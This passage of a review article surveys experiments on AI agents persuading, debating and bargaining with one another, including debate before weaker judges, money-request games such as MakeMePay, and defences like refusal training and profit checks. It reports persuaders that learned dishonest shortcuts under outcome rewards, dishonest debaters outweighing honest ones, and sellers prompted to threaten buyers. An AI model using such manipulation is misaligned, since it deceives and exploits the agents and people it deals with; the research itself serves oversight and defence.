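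Zhao and colleagues looked for the cause inside one target model, Qwen2.5-7B. In its final layer, each token of the persuader's conclusion got about twenty times as much attention as each token of the explanation. When they hid the conclusion but left the explanation visible, the target no longer changed its answer. They acknowledge that this is weaker evidence than it seems, because hiding the conclusion can also hide which answer the persuader recommended.

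A weak agent in the middle of a chain can also make a strong persuader less effective. Qwen3-32B persuaded Hunyuan-7B in 54.2% of factual cases when it argued directly, but in only 19.6% when Llama-3-8B relayed the argument. On matters of opinion, an intermediary occasionally helped. Hunyuan-7B with reasoning persuaded Hunyuan-7B without reasoning in 63.9% of direct attempts and 65.5% of attempts through Llama-3-8B.

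### Whether the change lasts

A target may hold a new position only while the persuader is pressing it. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (2026) checks for this by repeating the original question without the persuasive context and counting a change only if the answer stays changed. Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) instead asked eight unrelated questions before a final check. With tactics such as appeals to authority or urgency, GPT-4.1-nano changed its position in 85% to 91% of trials, but about a quarter of those changes had reversed by the final check. Llama-3.1-8B changed its position less often, in 66% to 81% of trials, and almost never changed back. A model that changes its position more often at first may therefore also change back more often.

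Jeong and colleagues also tested whether persuasion affects an agent's later work on an unrelated task. After hearing arguments on a public issue such as online privacy, an agent spent 56% longer on web research and visited 16.3% more domains than a baseline agent. But an agent's susceptibility to persuasion did not reliably predict the size of these changes, so a persuasion score may do little to predict how an agent will behave afterwards.

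### Good and bad persuasion

A better-informed agent may persuade a weaker one to correct a mistake or to abandon a correct answer. A wider capability gap could make both outcomes more common, and a score that counts only changes of position cannot distinguish them.

Suppose a weak model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and a strong model gets 90 right. The strong model is right on 35 questions that the weak one gets wrong, and wrong on 5 that the weak one gets right. If the strong model argues sincerely for its own answers, the weak model will end up with 90 correct answers if it always gives way and stay at 60 if it never does. If the strong model argues for a wrong answer every time, a weak model that always gives way will end up with no correct answers.

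Most targets fall between these extremes. Let h be the chance that a target with a wrong answer accepts a correct argument, and w the chance that a target with a right answer accepts an incorrect one. On average, the target gains 35h − 5w correct answers from the sincere adviser and loses 60w to the deceptive one. If h and w are both 50%, it gains 15 and loses 30. A good target has a high h and a low w, so an experiment has to measure both.

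Few of the experiments between models measure both h and w. Zhao and colleagues' factual questions and Bozdag and colleagues' misconceptions measure only w. A target that never changed its answer would appear perfectly resistant on either test, even though it would also reject every correction. Experiments on opinions and moral dilemmas measure neither h nor w, because those questions have no agreed answer.

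The choice of score can also hide the difference. In *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM*, Roy (2025) has a convincer and a skeptic, both models with assigned personas, argue over propagandistic statements. Roy measures persuasion as the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the skeptic's beliefs before and after the conversation. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are but not the direction of the change, so a skeptic whose confidence in a true statement rises from 50% to 90% gets the same score as one whose confidence falls from 50% to 10%.

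*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) gives the clearest comparison of persuasion toward truth and toward falsehood, though its targets were people rather than models. Participants took an online quiz for a reward while a persuader argued for either the correct answer or an incorrect one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more persuasive than human persuaders who had an incentive to succeed, whichever answer it argued for. It made people's answers more accurate when it argued for the truth and less accurate when it argued for a falsehood. For persuasion between models, the best evidence of this kind comes from debate experiments, which record whether the judge reaches the right answer.

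### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate gives a weaker agent two opposing experts instead of one. The standard protocol uses a question with one correct and one incorrect answer:

1. The experimenter assigns one answer to each debater. Both debaters usually run on the same model, so neither has an advantage in ability.
2. The debaters may also get material that the judge cannot see, such as the story that the question is about.
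3. Each debater argues for its answer, reads the other's argument and replies, for a fixed number of rounds.
4. The judge reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

The score is the percentage of questions that the judge gets right. Experimenters compare it with the judge's accuracy when it answers alone and its accuracy in consultancy, where the adviser may be defending the wrong answer.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues reported the best-known results in 2024, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their judges answered questions about stories that only the debaters could read. With debate, model judges got 76% right, compared with 48% without help, and human judges got 88% right, compared with 60%. Making the debaters more persuasive also made the judges more accurate.

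Later that year, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the experimenters assigned the consultant's answer at random. It also beat the judge working alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not, but the results were mixed on tasks without that difference in information. Stronger debaters improved the judge's accuracy, but by less than in earlier work.

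The evidence that debate helps a judge is weaker when the judge lacks ability than when it lacks information, and a capability gap is mostly a lack of ability. If the dispute is about a story, one debater can quote the relevant sentence and the judge will understand it. If the dispute is about a proof, the honest debater can point to the faulty step, but the judge may not be able to see what is wrong with it.

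Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but not far behind. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate's advantage over consultancy shrank when the judge was the same size as the debaters. In *Pretraining on the Test Set Is No Longer All You Need*, the weakest judge could not tell the debaters apart. The two experiments used different tasks, so they do not show how wide the gap can be before debate stops helping. Researchers studying scaling laws for oversight try to estimate how quickly a weaker overseer's chance of success falls as the gap grows.

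### Unequal advocates

The standard protocol gives both sides equally capable debaters, but two principals in a real dispute might have unequal ones. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested unequal debaters on 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. The human judges had disagreed in every case, so competent experts could defend either side.

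Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both parties. Twenty judge configurations then decided the cases, each time after reading arguments by two different advocates. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so an advocate should win half its cases if only the merits matter. Any consistent departure from half measures the advocate's effect.

Every judge favoured some advocates over others. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won between 58% and about 70% of cases, depending on the judge. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-4o against GPT-5.1, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of cases.

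The leading closed models were harder to sway than some open ones. In the most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate won 66% to 79% of cases when Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5.1 judged, compared with 83% to 91% when two DeepSeek models did. But a judge that is hard to sway is not necessarily a good one. The judge that advocates affected least on average was a small model, and they would affect a judge that decides at random even less. Suttle and Lillis's follow-up tests suggest that some judges seemed independent because they could not tell strong arguments from weak ones.

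The advocates sometimes had only the facts of the case and sometimes also had a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. Averaged over the ten configurations of large models, the stronger advocate won 63% to 64% of cases in both conditions. If stronger advocates won by thinking of better points, the summary should have helped the weaker ones catch up, so much of the stronger advocate's advantage seems to lie in how it presents a point.

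These cases have no agreed right answer, so the experiment cannot show how often a stronger advocate won a case it should have lost. The advocates also wrote their arguments without replying to each other. Replies might have helped the weaker advocate by letting it expose errors, or hurt it by giving the stronger advocate another turn.

### Whether truth is easier to defend

The case for debate rests on the premise, stated in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer conflicts with something true, and the debater defending it has to hide every such conflict, while the honest debater needs to find only one. The judge can then check that single point, which it may be able to do even if it can't judge the whole question.

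The premise can fail in several ways. The honest debater may be too weak to find the flaw, or the judge too weak to recognise it. A dishonest debater can also make its argument so long and complicated that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot find the mistake. And a judge may respond more to length and confidence than to the flaw, as Zhao and colleagues' targets did. That experiment had no opponent defending the correct answer, so it does not show whether one could have overcome the effect.

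Models seem harder to persuade when a question has a clear answer. *Moral Persuasion in Large Language Models* paired a strong persuader, Llama-3.1-70B, with the highly susceptible Claude 3 Haiku. The persuader changed the probability that Claude 3 Haiku would choose a given action by 0.49 on average in ambiguous dilemmas, but by only 0.06 in dilemmas with a clearly better option, even though nobody was arguing for that option.

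Sincerity may explain part of the advantage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* used subjective questions and recorded each model's view before the debate. Models were more persuasive when they defended what they already believed. Bozdag and colleagues likewise found that persuaders did better the more strongly they agreed with the claim. Since a model's beliefs about facts are usually correct, debaters in factual experiments may win when arguing for the truth partly because they believe it. Sincerity would give them no advantage over an opponent that sincerely believed something false.

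A better debater's advantage could outweigh the advantage of arguing for the truth. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, model judges sided with the honest debater 76% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 200 rating points under the Elo formula. If the advantages of honesty and skill are additive, a dishonest debater rated 200 points higher would win half its debates, and one rated 400 points higher would win 76%. In Suttle and Lillis's most unequal pairing, the stronger advocate's win rates correspond to leads of about 90 to 390 points, depending on the judge. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ, but it suggests that an honest agent could often lose to a dishonest one with a much stronger model.

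Some of truth's advantage may also come from models' reluctance to lie. GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, often corrected the false claims that Dementaviciute and colleagues asked it to defend. Training could remove that reluctance. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded a persuader only for the outcome and tested it on cases from the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court. The persuader learned effective but dishonest shortcuts, and the training could also make it worse at detecting fabricated claims. Neither prompts describing honest strategies nor earlier training on honest examples reliably prevented this. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but each debater faced an opponent that could point out its errors.

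## Games in which one agent asks another for money

In money-request games, the agent being asked loses money if it gives in, whereas the target in most persuasion experiments loses nothing by changing its mind.

In OpenAI's version, MakeMePay, the requester plays a successful con artist. The holder is told that it has just received $100 and should use it rationally. In the tests reported in OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024), each requester had 1,000 conversations with GPT-4o as the holder. o1 got money in 27% of its conversations, but payments averaged only about $15, so it took 4% of the total available. In OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card*, GPT-4.5 got money most often, in 57% of conversations, partly by asking for as little as $2 or $3. Deep research, an OpenAI system built for long research tasks, took the most money, 21% of the total.

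MakeMePay uses one fixed holder, so it can rank requesters but cannot measure how much their results depend on the holder. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) varies the model in both roles. In its Adversarial Resource Extraction Game, the requester plays a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, and the holder plays someone who has just won $100 in a lottery. They talk for up to ten turns, and a judge model counts only money that the holder hands over immediately and without conditions. Each of eight models played every other model five times in each role, for a total of 280 games.

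The rank correlation between a model's rating as a requester and its rating as a holder was only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best requester but the fifth-best holder, and GPT-5.2 was the best holder but the fifth-best requester. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that persuading and resisting are distinct abilities, but eight models are too few to establish that. With eight models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the linear correlation between the same ratings was higher, at 0.63.

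Every model also had a higher rating as a holder than as a requester, mostly because of the rules. The holder starts with all the money, and requesters took about $20 per game on average. Under the Elo formula, a score of 0.2 corresponds to a rating deficit of about 240 points, close to the average difference of 216 between the two roles.

The share of money handed over varied more with the model holding it than with the model asking for it. Averaged across opponents, holders gave away between 4% and 37% of the money, while requesters took between 11% and 28%.

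### Splitting the result between requester and holder

Sadab and colleagues measured this difference with a larger tournament. Its fifteen agents included frontier models, small open models and two models the team had trained to persuade. In each game, a requester tries to raise money for a cause from a holder. The requester may use emotion, urgency or logic, but not threats, coercion or deception. The holder may donate or invest if it thinks that reasonable, but is instructed to prioritise keeping as much as possible. Both write private notes before each message. Every pair met ten times with alternating roles, and 1,049 of the 1,050 scheduled games finished.

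All the results depend on the judge model, Grok 4.1 Fast. Its two readings agreed on 98.4% of the holders' 8,882 replies. On 60 randomly chosen replies, its figures differed from human annotators' by $0.22 on average. It did much worse on replies chosen for their difficulty, but the team estimates that judging errors on ordinary replies account for under 1% of the variation in results.

The round robin makes it possible to separate the requester's effect from the holder's. Suppose holder X gives $10 to requester A and $14 to requester B, while holder Y gives $50 to A and $54 to B. Changing the holder moves the result by $40, and changing the requester moves it by $4. If Y gave B $74 instead, the agents' averages could not fully explain the extra $20, and the remainder would be an effect of that particular pairing. Playing each pairing several times shows how much results vary by chance. The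 model is therefore:

amount transferred = overall average + requester effect + holder effect + pairing effect + chance

Sadab and colleagues estimated that the agent holding the money accounted for 47% of the variance in results, the agent requesting it for 2%, and the particular pairing for 3%. Almost all the rest was variation between games played by the same two agents in the same roles.

A few extreme agents could have produced much of this difference. Three holders gave away almost nothing, and the two agents trained to persuade gave away a lot. The team therefore repeated the calculation without them:

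| Agents included | Games | Holder's share of variance | Requester's share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fifteen | 1,049 | 46.7% | 2.1% |
| Without the three toughest holders | 839 | 41.4% | 3.1% |
| Without the two trained persuaders | 779 | 29.2% | 2.4% |
| Without either group | 599 | 22.3% | 4.3% |

These percentages make the contrast look larger than it is in dollars, because variance squares differences. In the example with X and Y, the holder matters ten times as much in dollars but a hundred times as much in variance. Based on the square roots of the tournament figures, the typical dollar difference between holders was almost five times that between requesters. Without the extreme agents, it was a little over twice as large, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 3 times, so the requester's effect was not negligible.

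The results for individual agents show how little a capability gap helped the asking side:

| Agent | Share taken as requester | Share given away as holder |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-4 | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 1.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 21.5% | 38.8% |
| Mistral-Nemo | 14.6% | 42.8% |

Gemma-3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, raised as much money as GPT-5.4 but lost three times as much when it was the holder. The four agents that gave away the most were all small open models, including the two trained persuaders, so weak agents seem to be more vulnerable. But general ability did not reliably predict how much an agent gave away. Qwen3-8B, with 8 billion parameters, gave away 12.4%, about the same as GPT-5.4, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave away 30.2%. Sakhawat and Sadab likewise found no significant link between performance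 and a model's price or the length of text it can process, though both are crude measures of ability.

### What the toughest holders did

Most games ended near one extreme. The holder gave nothing in 47% of games and everything in 11%. In only 3% did the holder give more than half but not all of the money. If requesters usually wore holders down over many turns, more games should have ended that way.

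The size of the first gift largely predicted whether the holder would give away everything. Holders went on to do so in 4% of games when their first gift was $5 or less, 80% when it was $25 to $50, and 95% when it was above $50. The timing of the first gift mattered much less. Games in which the holder first gave on turn 1 ended with 38.5% of the money given away, compared with 41.6% when it first gave later. A large first gift may not cause the later ones, since a generous holder would probably give a lot throughout.

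The holders that lost the least usually refused the opening request. Across the fifteen holders, the rank correlation between first-turn refusal and total losses was −0.73. Because a first-turn gift counts toward total losses, Sadab and colleagues also measured refusal in a random half of each holder's games and losses in the other half. The correlation was still −0.75. With only 20 games per agent, it was −0.74, so a short test of first replies could identify most of the vulnerable holders.

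Holders could keep most of their money by refusing requests or by giving small amounts. Every holder that refused at least three-quarters of opening requests gave away less than 13% of its money overall. Gemini-2.5-Flash refused only 27% of opening requests but gave away 10.8% of its money, because its first-turn gifts averaged $4.53.

Sakhawat and Sadab seem to have found the opposite. In their game, explicit refusals such as "no" were associated with slightly larger losses, and requests for proof or credentials with smaller ones. The two results are compatible because the papers measure different things. Sadab and colleagues count any first reply that gives no money as a refusal, including one that asks for credentials. Sakhawat and Sadab counted particular kinds of wording throughout the game, and a holder under more pressure has more occasions to say no.

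Agents sometimes noticed persuasion and still gave money away. Claude Opus 4.6 named a persuasion attempt in its private notes on 21.5% of turns, almost as often as Grok-4 (23.5%), yet it gave away about a hundred times as much money. In comparisons across turns by the same agent, however, the agent holding the money was less likely to give it away on turns when it noted such an attempt.

### Retraining each side

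All the holders had the same instructions, so Sadab and colleagues suspected that training explained the differences in refusal. They first tested this by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, or training it further, on 8,000 persuasive conversations about subjects such as charity, health and finance. They trained it only on the persuader's part, so its training included almost no examples of anyone declining a request.

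As the holder, the fine-tuned model gave away 83.5% of its money, compared with 12.4% for the original. Fine-tuning raised the chance that it gave something on the first turn from 14% to 71%. A company training a sales or fundraising assistant could cause the same damage without noticing. Tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests would not detect it, because the game contains no such requests.

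The training did little to help the model get money. As a requester, the fine-tuned model took 19.8% of the money. The original took 9.1% overall, but technical failures ended half of its games on the first turn, and it took about 18% in the others. The comparison is rough because the original's opponents included the fine-tuned model, which was generous.

This experiment does not show that the missing refusals caused the collapse. The team did not train another copy on similar conversations that included refusals, so fine-tuning of almost any kind might have had some of the same effect. The fine-tuned model also ran as a compressed local copy, while the original ran on a provider's servers.

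In the second experiment, the team tried to add refusal through distillation, in which a small student model learns to imitate a stronger one. The student was the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B. The team trained one copy as a holder on 842 replies by Grok-4 and Grok 4.1 Fast from games in which they gave nothing, and a separate copy as a requester on 595 messages by two DeepSeek models from games in which they raised money.

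The distilled holder gave away 1.0% of its money, compared with 94.8% for the original student. The distilled requester raised its takings from 43.6% to 68.0%. The four agents then played one another, with these shares changing hands:

| Requester | Against the original holder | Against the distilled holder |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.6% | 0.0% |
| Distilled | 99.0% | 2.1% |

The owner of a weak holder clearly gained more from improving the holder than from any change of requester. However, the table is not a fair comparison between training the requester and training the holder, because the original requester already took 90.6% from the original holder, which left only 9.4 points to gain. The separate requester test, against two other small models, left more room for improvement. The distilled requester gained 24.4 of a possible 56.4 points in that test, or 43% of the available improvement,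 while the distilled holder achieved 99% of the improvement available to it.

The holder's task was also easier to learn. Its examples came only from games in which the teacher refused everything, so it needed only to copy those refusals, while a requester has to find an argument that works on a particular opponent. The team tested the distilled holder only against requesters built on the same small model, so a frontier requester might still have persuaded it to give money.

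### What the result depends on

The requester may account for little of the variance only because these fifteen requesters wrote similar messages. By their own descriptions, more than a third of their messages aimed to build rapport or express gratitude, and under 1% made an explicitly logical argument. Sadab and colleagues anticipated this objection by having the requester speak for one identifiable person in half the games and for a group in a humanitarian crisis in the other half. This changed the text considerably, with requesters naming a particular individual in 80% of messages about one person and 44% of messages about a group.

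Requesters raised almost the same share of the money for one person (19.8%) as for a group (22.0%). An equivalence test ruled out a difference of more than 0.2 standard deviations, or about $6.50. This is only a partial answer, because $6.50 is almost a third of the average transfer and both versions were charity appeals under the same rules. A requester that could show evidence, offer something in return or make a binding promise might have more influence. The distilled requester's gains also show that a better pitch can matter when the holder is neither certain to refuse nor certain to pay.

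Some of the holder's large share may measure obedience. Every holder's prompt said to keep as much money as possible, and some models may simply follow that instruction more strictly. Four models played in both this tournament and the earlier one, where the prompt said that the holder could spend on something it genuinely thought worthwhile but should be careful. All four gave away less under the later prompt:

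| Holder | Earlier tournament | Later tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 13.1% | 0.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 18.2% | 1.9% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 21.5% | 10.8% |

The opponents and the requirement to write private notes also changed, so the wording may explain only part of the drop. But instructions can greatly affect how much agents help each other. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), agents with their own tasks could also do favours for a requester. With only four turns, they did none, but the favour rate rose to 87% after the experimenters added an instruction to help when possible.

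Sadab and colleagues acknowledge that a neutral prompt might shrink the holder's share, but they did not test one. *Make Me Pay*, which adapts OpenAI's test to the Inspect evaluation software, includes three prompts for the holder: an instruction to be cautious, a warning about deception that forbids giving, and an instruction to give the money away as soon as possible. A round robin under each prompt would show how much of the difference between holders remains when the instructions change.

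The most serious limit on applying the result to markets is that the game has no gains from trade. The holder loses whatever the requester wins, and the causes are fictional. In the earlier tournament, requesters invented names, organisations and stories of hardship that holders could not check. A holder's best strategy is therefore to refuse every request, and a program that always answered "no" would get a perfect score.

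The same program would fail in the lamp sale, where a buyer willing to pay $60 that refused every price would keep its money but get none of the $20 surplus. An agent that handles refunds would have a similar problem, because it has to pay genuine claims as well as reject false ones. The distilled holder's 1% loss does not measure whether it could tell them apart. Measuring this would require an experiment that mixes requests worth granting with requests worth refusing and penalises both kinds of mistake.

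When a deal can benefit both sides, the side with the money does not always matter more. In Zhu and colleagues' haggling experiments, the choice of model for the seller, who asks for the money, affected the price more than the choice of model for the buyer.

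## Training, tools and rules that protect a weaker agent

A defence for a weaker agent must reduce its losses to a stronger one while still letting it close worthwhile deals. A model trained only to refuse, like the distilled holder in the money-request games, may achieve only the first. In bargaining, multiplying surplus share by deal rate accounts for both.

### Training an agent to bargain

Bergemann and colleagues found that training can raise or lower this score in two small Qwen3 models. They first trained the models to imitate transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 bargaining with itself, then used reinforcement learning to train them against GPT-4.1.

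Imitation helped the 8-billion-parameter model as a buyer. Against GPT-4.1, its surplus share rose from 22.4% to 40.8% and its deal rate from 53.5% to 69.8%, so its score, the product of the two, rose from 12.0% to 28.5%. Before imitation, the 14-billion-parameter model closed 97.3% of its deals as a seller and kept 39.4% of the surplus, for a score of 38%. Afterward, it closed only 49.3%. The trained sellers kept 51% to 68% of the surplus, depending on the price of the goods, so even at 68% its score would have fallen to about 34%.

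Reinforcement learning then undid most of both effects. The larger model closed 99.0% of its deals as a seller, but its share fell back to 40.2%. Bergemann and colleagues blame the reward, because its surplus component was zero whether an agent sensibly walked away or accepted a loss. When no good deal existed, the smaller model sold to o3-mini at a loss in 6.5% of negotiations, compared with 4.0% before any training and 0.25% after imitation alone.

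In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B, a 30-billion-parameter model, as a buyer. Its reward was its share of the surplus for a good deal, zero for no deal, and −1 for offering more than its budget. During training, the seller was a copy of the same model without this training, and software blocked any sale below the seller's cost.

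The buyer improved unevenly during training. Before training, it opened close to its budget. It soon learned to open much lower, then went so low that sellers walked away and the deal rate fell to its lowest point. After about 20 of the 60 training iterations, it began making offers that sellers would engage with. By the end, it was opening low again while closing about 90% of its deals. In one test purchase with a budget of $56, the untrained buyer opened at $50 and jumped to $56 on its second turn. The trained buyer opened at $10 and bought the item for $30.

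The table shows each buyer's average reward and deal rate, first against the untrained Qwen seller and then against GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, which the buyer had never faced in training:

| Buyer | Reward, Qwen seller | Deals, Qwen seller | Reward, GPT-5.4 seller | Deals, GPT-5.4 seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, untrained | 0.013 | 73.4% | −0.274 | 60.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, trained | 0.766 | 92.0% | 0.408 | 75.0% |
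| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 0.402 | 91.8% | 0.182 | 91.4% |

The GPT-5.4 columns are the most direct test of whether training protects a weaker agent. The trained buyer earned more and closed more deals than the untrained model, so it met both conditions. It also earned more than GPT-5.4 did as a buyer but closed fewer deals, which would matter to a principal who needs the item.

One of the figures must be wrong, because Liu and colleagues also report that the trained buyer keeps 40.8% of the surplus on completed deals. A buyer that keeps that share in three-quarters of negotiations would average a reward of about 0.31, still well above GPT-5.4's 0.182.

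Training also made the buyer harder to bully. When the seller was prompted to insult and threaten the buyer, GPT-5.4's reward fell by more than two-thirds, to 0.126, while the trained buyer's fell by about a third, to 0.499. Against a seller that refused nearly every offer, the trained buyer still earned a reward of 0.117, while GPT-5.4 earned about zero.

The same approach works for sellers. *Learning to Sell* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-30B to sell three similar products to three buyers, each of whom could buy only one. The seller could send seven messages in total and at most three to any one buyer. It did not know what any buyer would pay.

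The reward was the seller's profit as a fraction of what it would earn by selling everything at list price, or −1 if it broke a rule, for example by quoting a price below cost. In one negotiation, the seller would have earned $277.91 by selling three video recorders at list price. It sold one, which had cost $55.99, for $140, and the $84.01 profit added 0.30 to its reward.

Training was a single pass through 960 groups of products. The seller first learned the rules, and its violation rate fell from 43.3% to 1.3%. Its deal rate dropped over the first 20 steps as it stopped accepting low opening bids, then recovered as its counteroffers improved. It also got better at working out which buyer valued which product, although the reward had no explicit term for matching buyers to products.

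On new products, the trained seller captured 42.5% of the possible list-price profit, compared with 39.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 31.5% for GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. It sold fewer of its items (64.7%) than DeepSeek-V4-Pro (73.4%) or GPT-5.4 (78.1%). The profit figures already account for missed sales, because an unsold item counts as zero profit. Much of the trained seller's advantage probably came from matching buyers with products better. It proposed 84.4% of the best pairings, compared with 60.4% for GPT-5.4.

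The trained seller also beat every other model in six altered markets, including ones with more buyers and an unfamiliar range of prices. But all the buyers in *Learning to Sell* were versions of the 30-billion-parameter buyer from the earlier project. The results show that a small trained seller can earn more than much larger models when selling to the same small buyers, but they don't show how it would do against a frontier buyer.

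A better prompt may achieve some of this without training. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that buyers did substantially better when they were prompted to reason about the opponent.

### Training an agent to accept good arguments and reject bad ones

The two conditions also apply to persuasion. A well-defended target should reject false arguments but still accept corrections. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) introduces a way to train models to do both.

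The researchers had two small models discuss trivia questions for up to four turns. At each turn, the models wrote several alternative replies, some when told to persuade and others when told to resist or to accept. A reply earned a point if its answer was correct, plus all the points earned by the replies that followed from it. The researchers then trained a model to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. They balanced the examples of resisting and accepting because resistance was more common in the data.

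They compared this with training on only one kind of example. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B gave the right answer after hearing an argument:

| Training | Started right, heard a false argument | Started wrong, heard a correct argument | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 59.2% | 43.2% |
| Accepting only | 27.6% | 57.4% | 42.5% |
| Resisting only | 54.7% | 19.4% | 37.1% |
| Balanced | 61.7% | 60.2% | 61.0% |

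Training only on resistance made the model worse overall because it accepted far fewer corrections. In the earlier example, a weak model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and its adviser gets 90 right. At the rates in the table, the untrained model would gain about 17 correct answers from a sincere adviser and lose 44 to a deceptive one. After resistance training, it would gain only 5 and lose 27. After balanced training, it would gain 19 and lose 23.

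Balanced training therefore meets both conditions on trivia, but it may not help as much in a negotiation. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that the trained model decided whether to change its answer by comparing the probabilities it assigned to the two answers. How confident the argument sounded made no significant difference. This comparison works when the model has some knowledge of the subject, but if a seller falsely claims that a lamp cost $45, the buyer's model has much less to check the claim against.

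Switching to a stronger model gives an agent little protection against false claims. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a judge model rate the credulity of agents that did not know the other side's limit, on a scale from 0 to 4 where 2 is neutral. Buyers scored 2.19 when they ran on a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.90 on Claude Opus 4.7. Sellers scored 2.63 and 2.29, respectively.

### Checking the profit before signing

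A program outside the model can stop an agent from signing an individually irrational contract. It works as follows:

1. The principal enters the figures that determine its profit, such as its budget or its costs.
2. The agent submits every offer and acceptance as a structured command, with the price and other terms in separate fields.
3. The program calculates the principal's profit from those terms.
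4. If the profit is negative, the program blocks the command, and the agent must keep negotiating or walk away.

Telling the agent to do the same calculation is less reliable. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, the prompts told every agent to work out its profit before acting and never to accept a loss, but some weaker sellers still accepted losses when they faced o3. Training can also leave a few violations. Liu and colleagues' trained buyer still went over budget in 0.1% of tests.

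A profit check does not prevent a poor split. In Liang and Xu's supply contract, a buyer offered $2,400 for 40 units that would bring in about $2,161. The check would block that offer, but if the seller then asked for $2,100, it would let the buyer accept for a profit of $61. The units cost the seller $1,200 to make, so the buyer would keep about 6% of the $961 total surplus. An even split would require a price of about $1,680, which the program cannot calculate without knowing the seller's costs.

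The principal could require a minimum profit, say $300, which would block any price above about $1,861. This protects the buyer's share when the surplus is large but blocks every deal when the surplus is under $300. The check then meets the first condition but not the second, and the principal has to guess where to set the minimum.

A hard limit can also help keep an agent's budget secret. If a payment system enforces a $60 budget for a lamp, the agent's prompt can give a target of $50 and leave out the real limit. The agent then cannot reveal its real budget, which some buyers did in Zhu and colleagues' haggling experiments. But an agent that treats $50 as its limit may reject a good deal at $55, unless it can ask its principal for more.

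### Letting a program set the price

An offer calculator goes further and takes the choice of price away from the model. *Measuring Bargaining Abilities of LLMs* (Xia, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which a fixed program sets the buyer's offers and the language model only writes the messages. For the lamp, such a program might offer $30, $40, $47 and $52 in turn and never exceed $60. The seller's arguments could change the wording of the buyer's replies but not the prices.

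When GPT-4 bargained over Amazon products without the calculator, with an early ChatGPT model as the seller, it closed only 37.6% of the deals that could have benefited both sides. Its total profit on those products was negative because it sometimes paid more than its budget. Xia and colleagues report that the calculator raised the buyer's deal rate from 26.67% to 88.88% and increased profits about tenfold, even for a model without the usual training to follow instructions.

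That is a clear success on both conditions, but the seller was weak by current standards. A stronger seller could notice a fixed pattern of concessions and wait for the next concession. A program that responds to the opponent's offers would be harder to exploit. The optimiser in de Avila-Armenta and colleagues' freight market responded this way and beat or matched every language model it competed with.

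Liu and colleagues object that offer calculators take strategic decisions away from the agent, but that may be the main reason for a principal with a weak agent to use one. The disadvantage is that someone has to write a pricing rule for each kind of deal, which is much harder for a contract with ten terms than for the sale of a lamp.

### Changing the rules of the exchange

A marketplace can also restrict both agents to numerical offers, which would stop a persuasive agent from arguing and a careless one from revealing its budget in conversation. But in Liang and Xu's experiments, the effect depended on the model's provider. When two copies of GPT-5-mini could exchange only numbers, the buyer's surplus share rose from 41.9% to 51.3%. With Google's mid-tier and flagship models, the same rule helped the seller. Each model negotiated against a copy of itself, so the results show which role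 gained but not whether the rule would protect a weaker agent.

In theory, a deadline favours whichever agent makes the last offer, and that could be the stronger or the weaker one. Liang and Xu kept the limit at ten rounds, as did Bergemann and colleagues, so their results cannot show which side a shorter deadline would help.

A fixed price for all customers would protect weak buyers more directly, because a seller like o3 could not charge more to buyers that concede quickly. But it would also prevent sales to buyers whose limits were between the seller's cost and the fixed price.

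Human approval is the most familiar safeguard, but Liang and Xu left it out to observe how the models bargain unaided. A person would probably catch the $2,400 contract. The $2,100 contract is harder to judge because it shows a profit, and the person would need a competing quote or some knowledge of the seller's costs to see how bad the split was. Approving every deal also loses much of the time saved by delegating, so a principal might review only large or unusual ones.

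### Cost, and whether the stronger side can do the same

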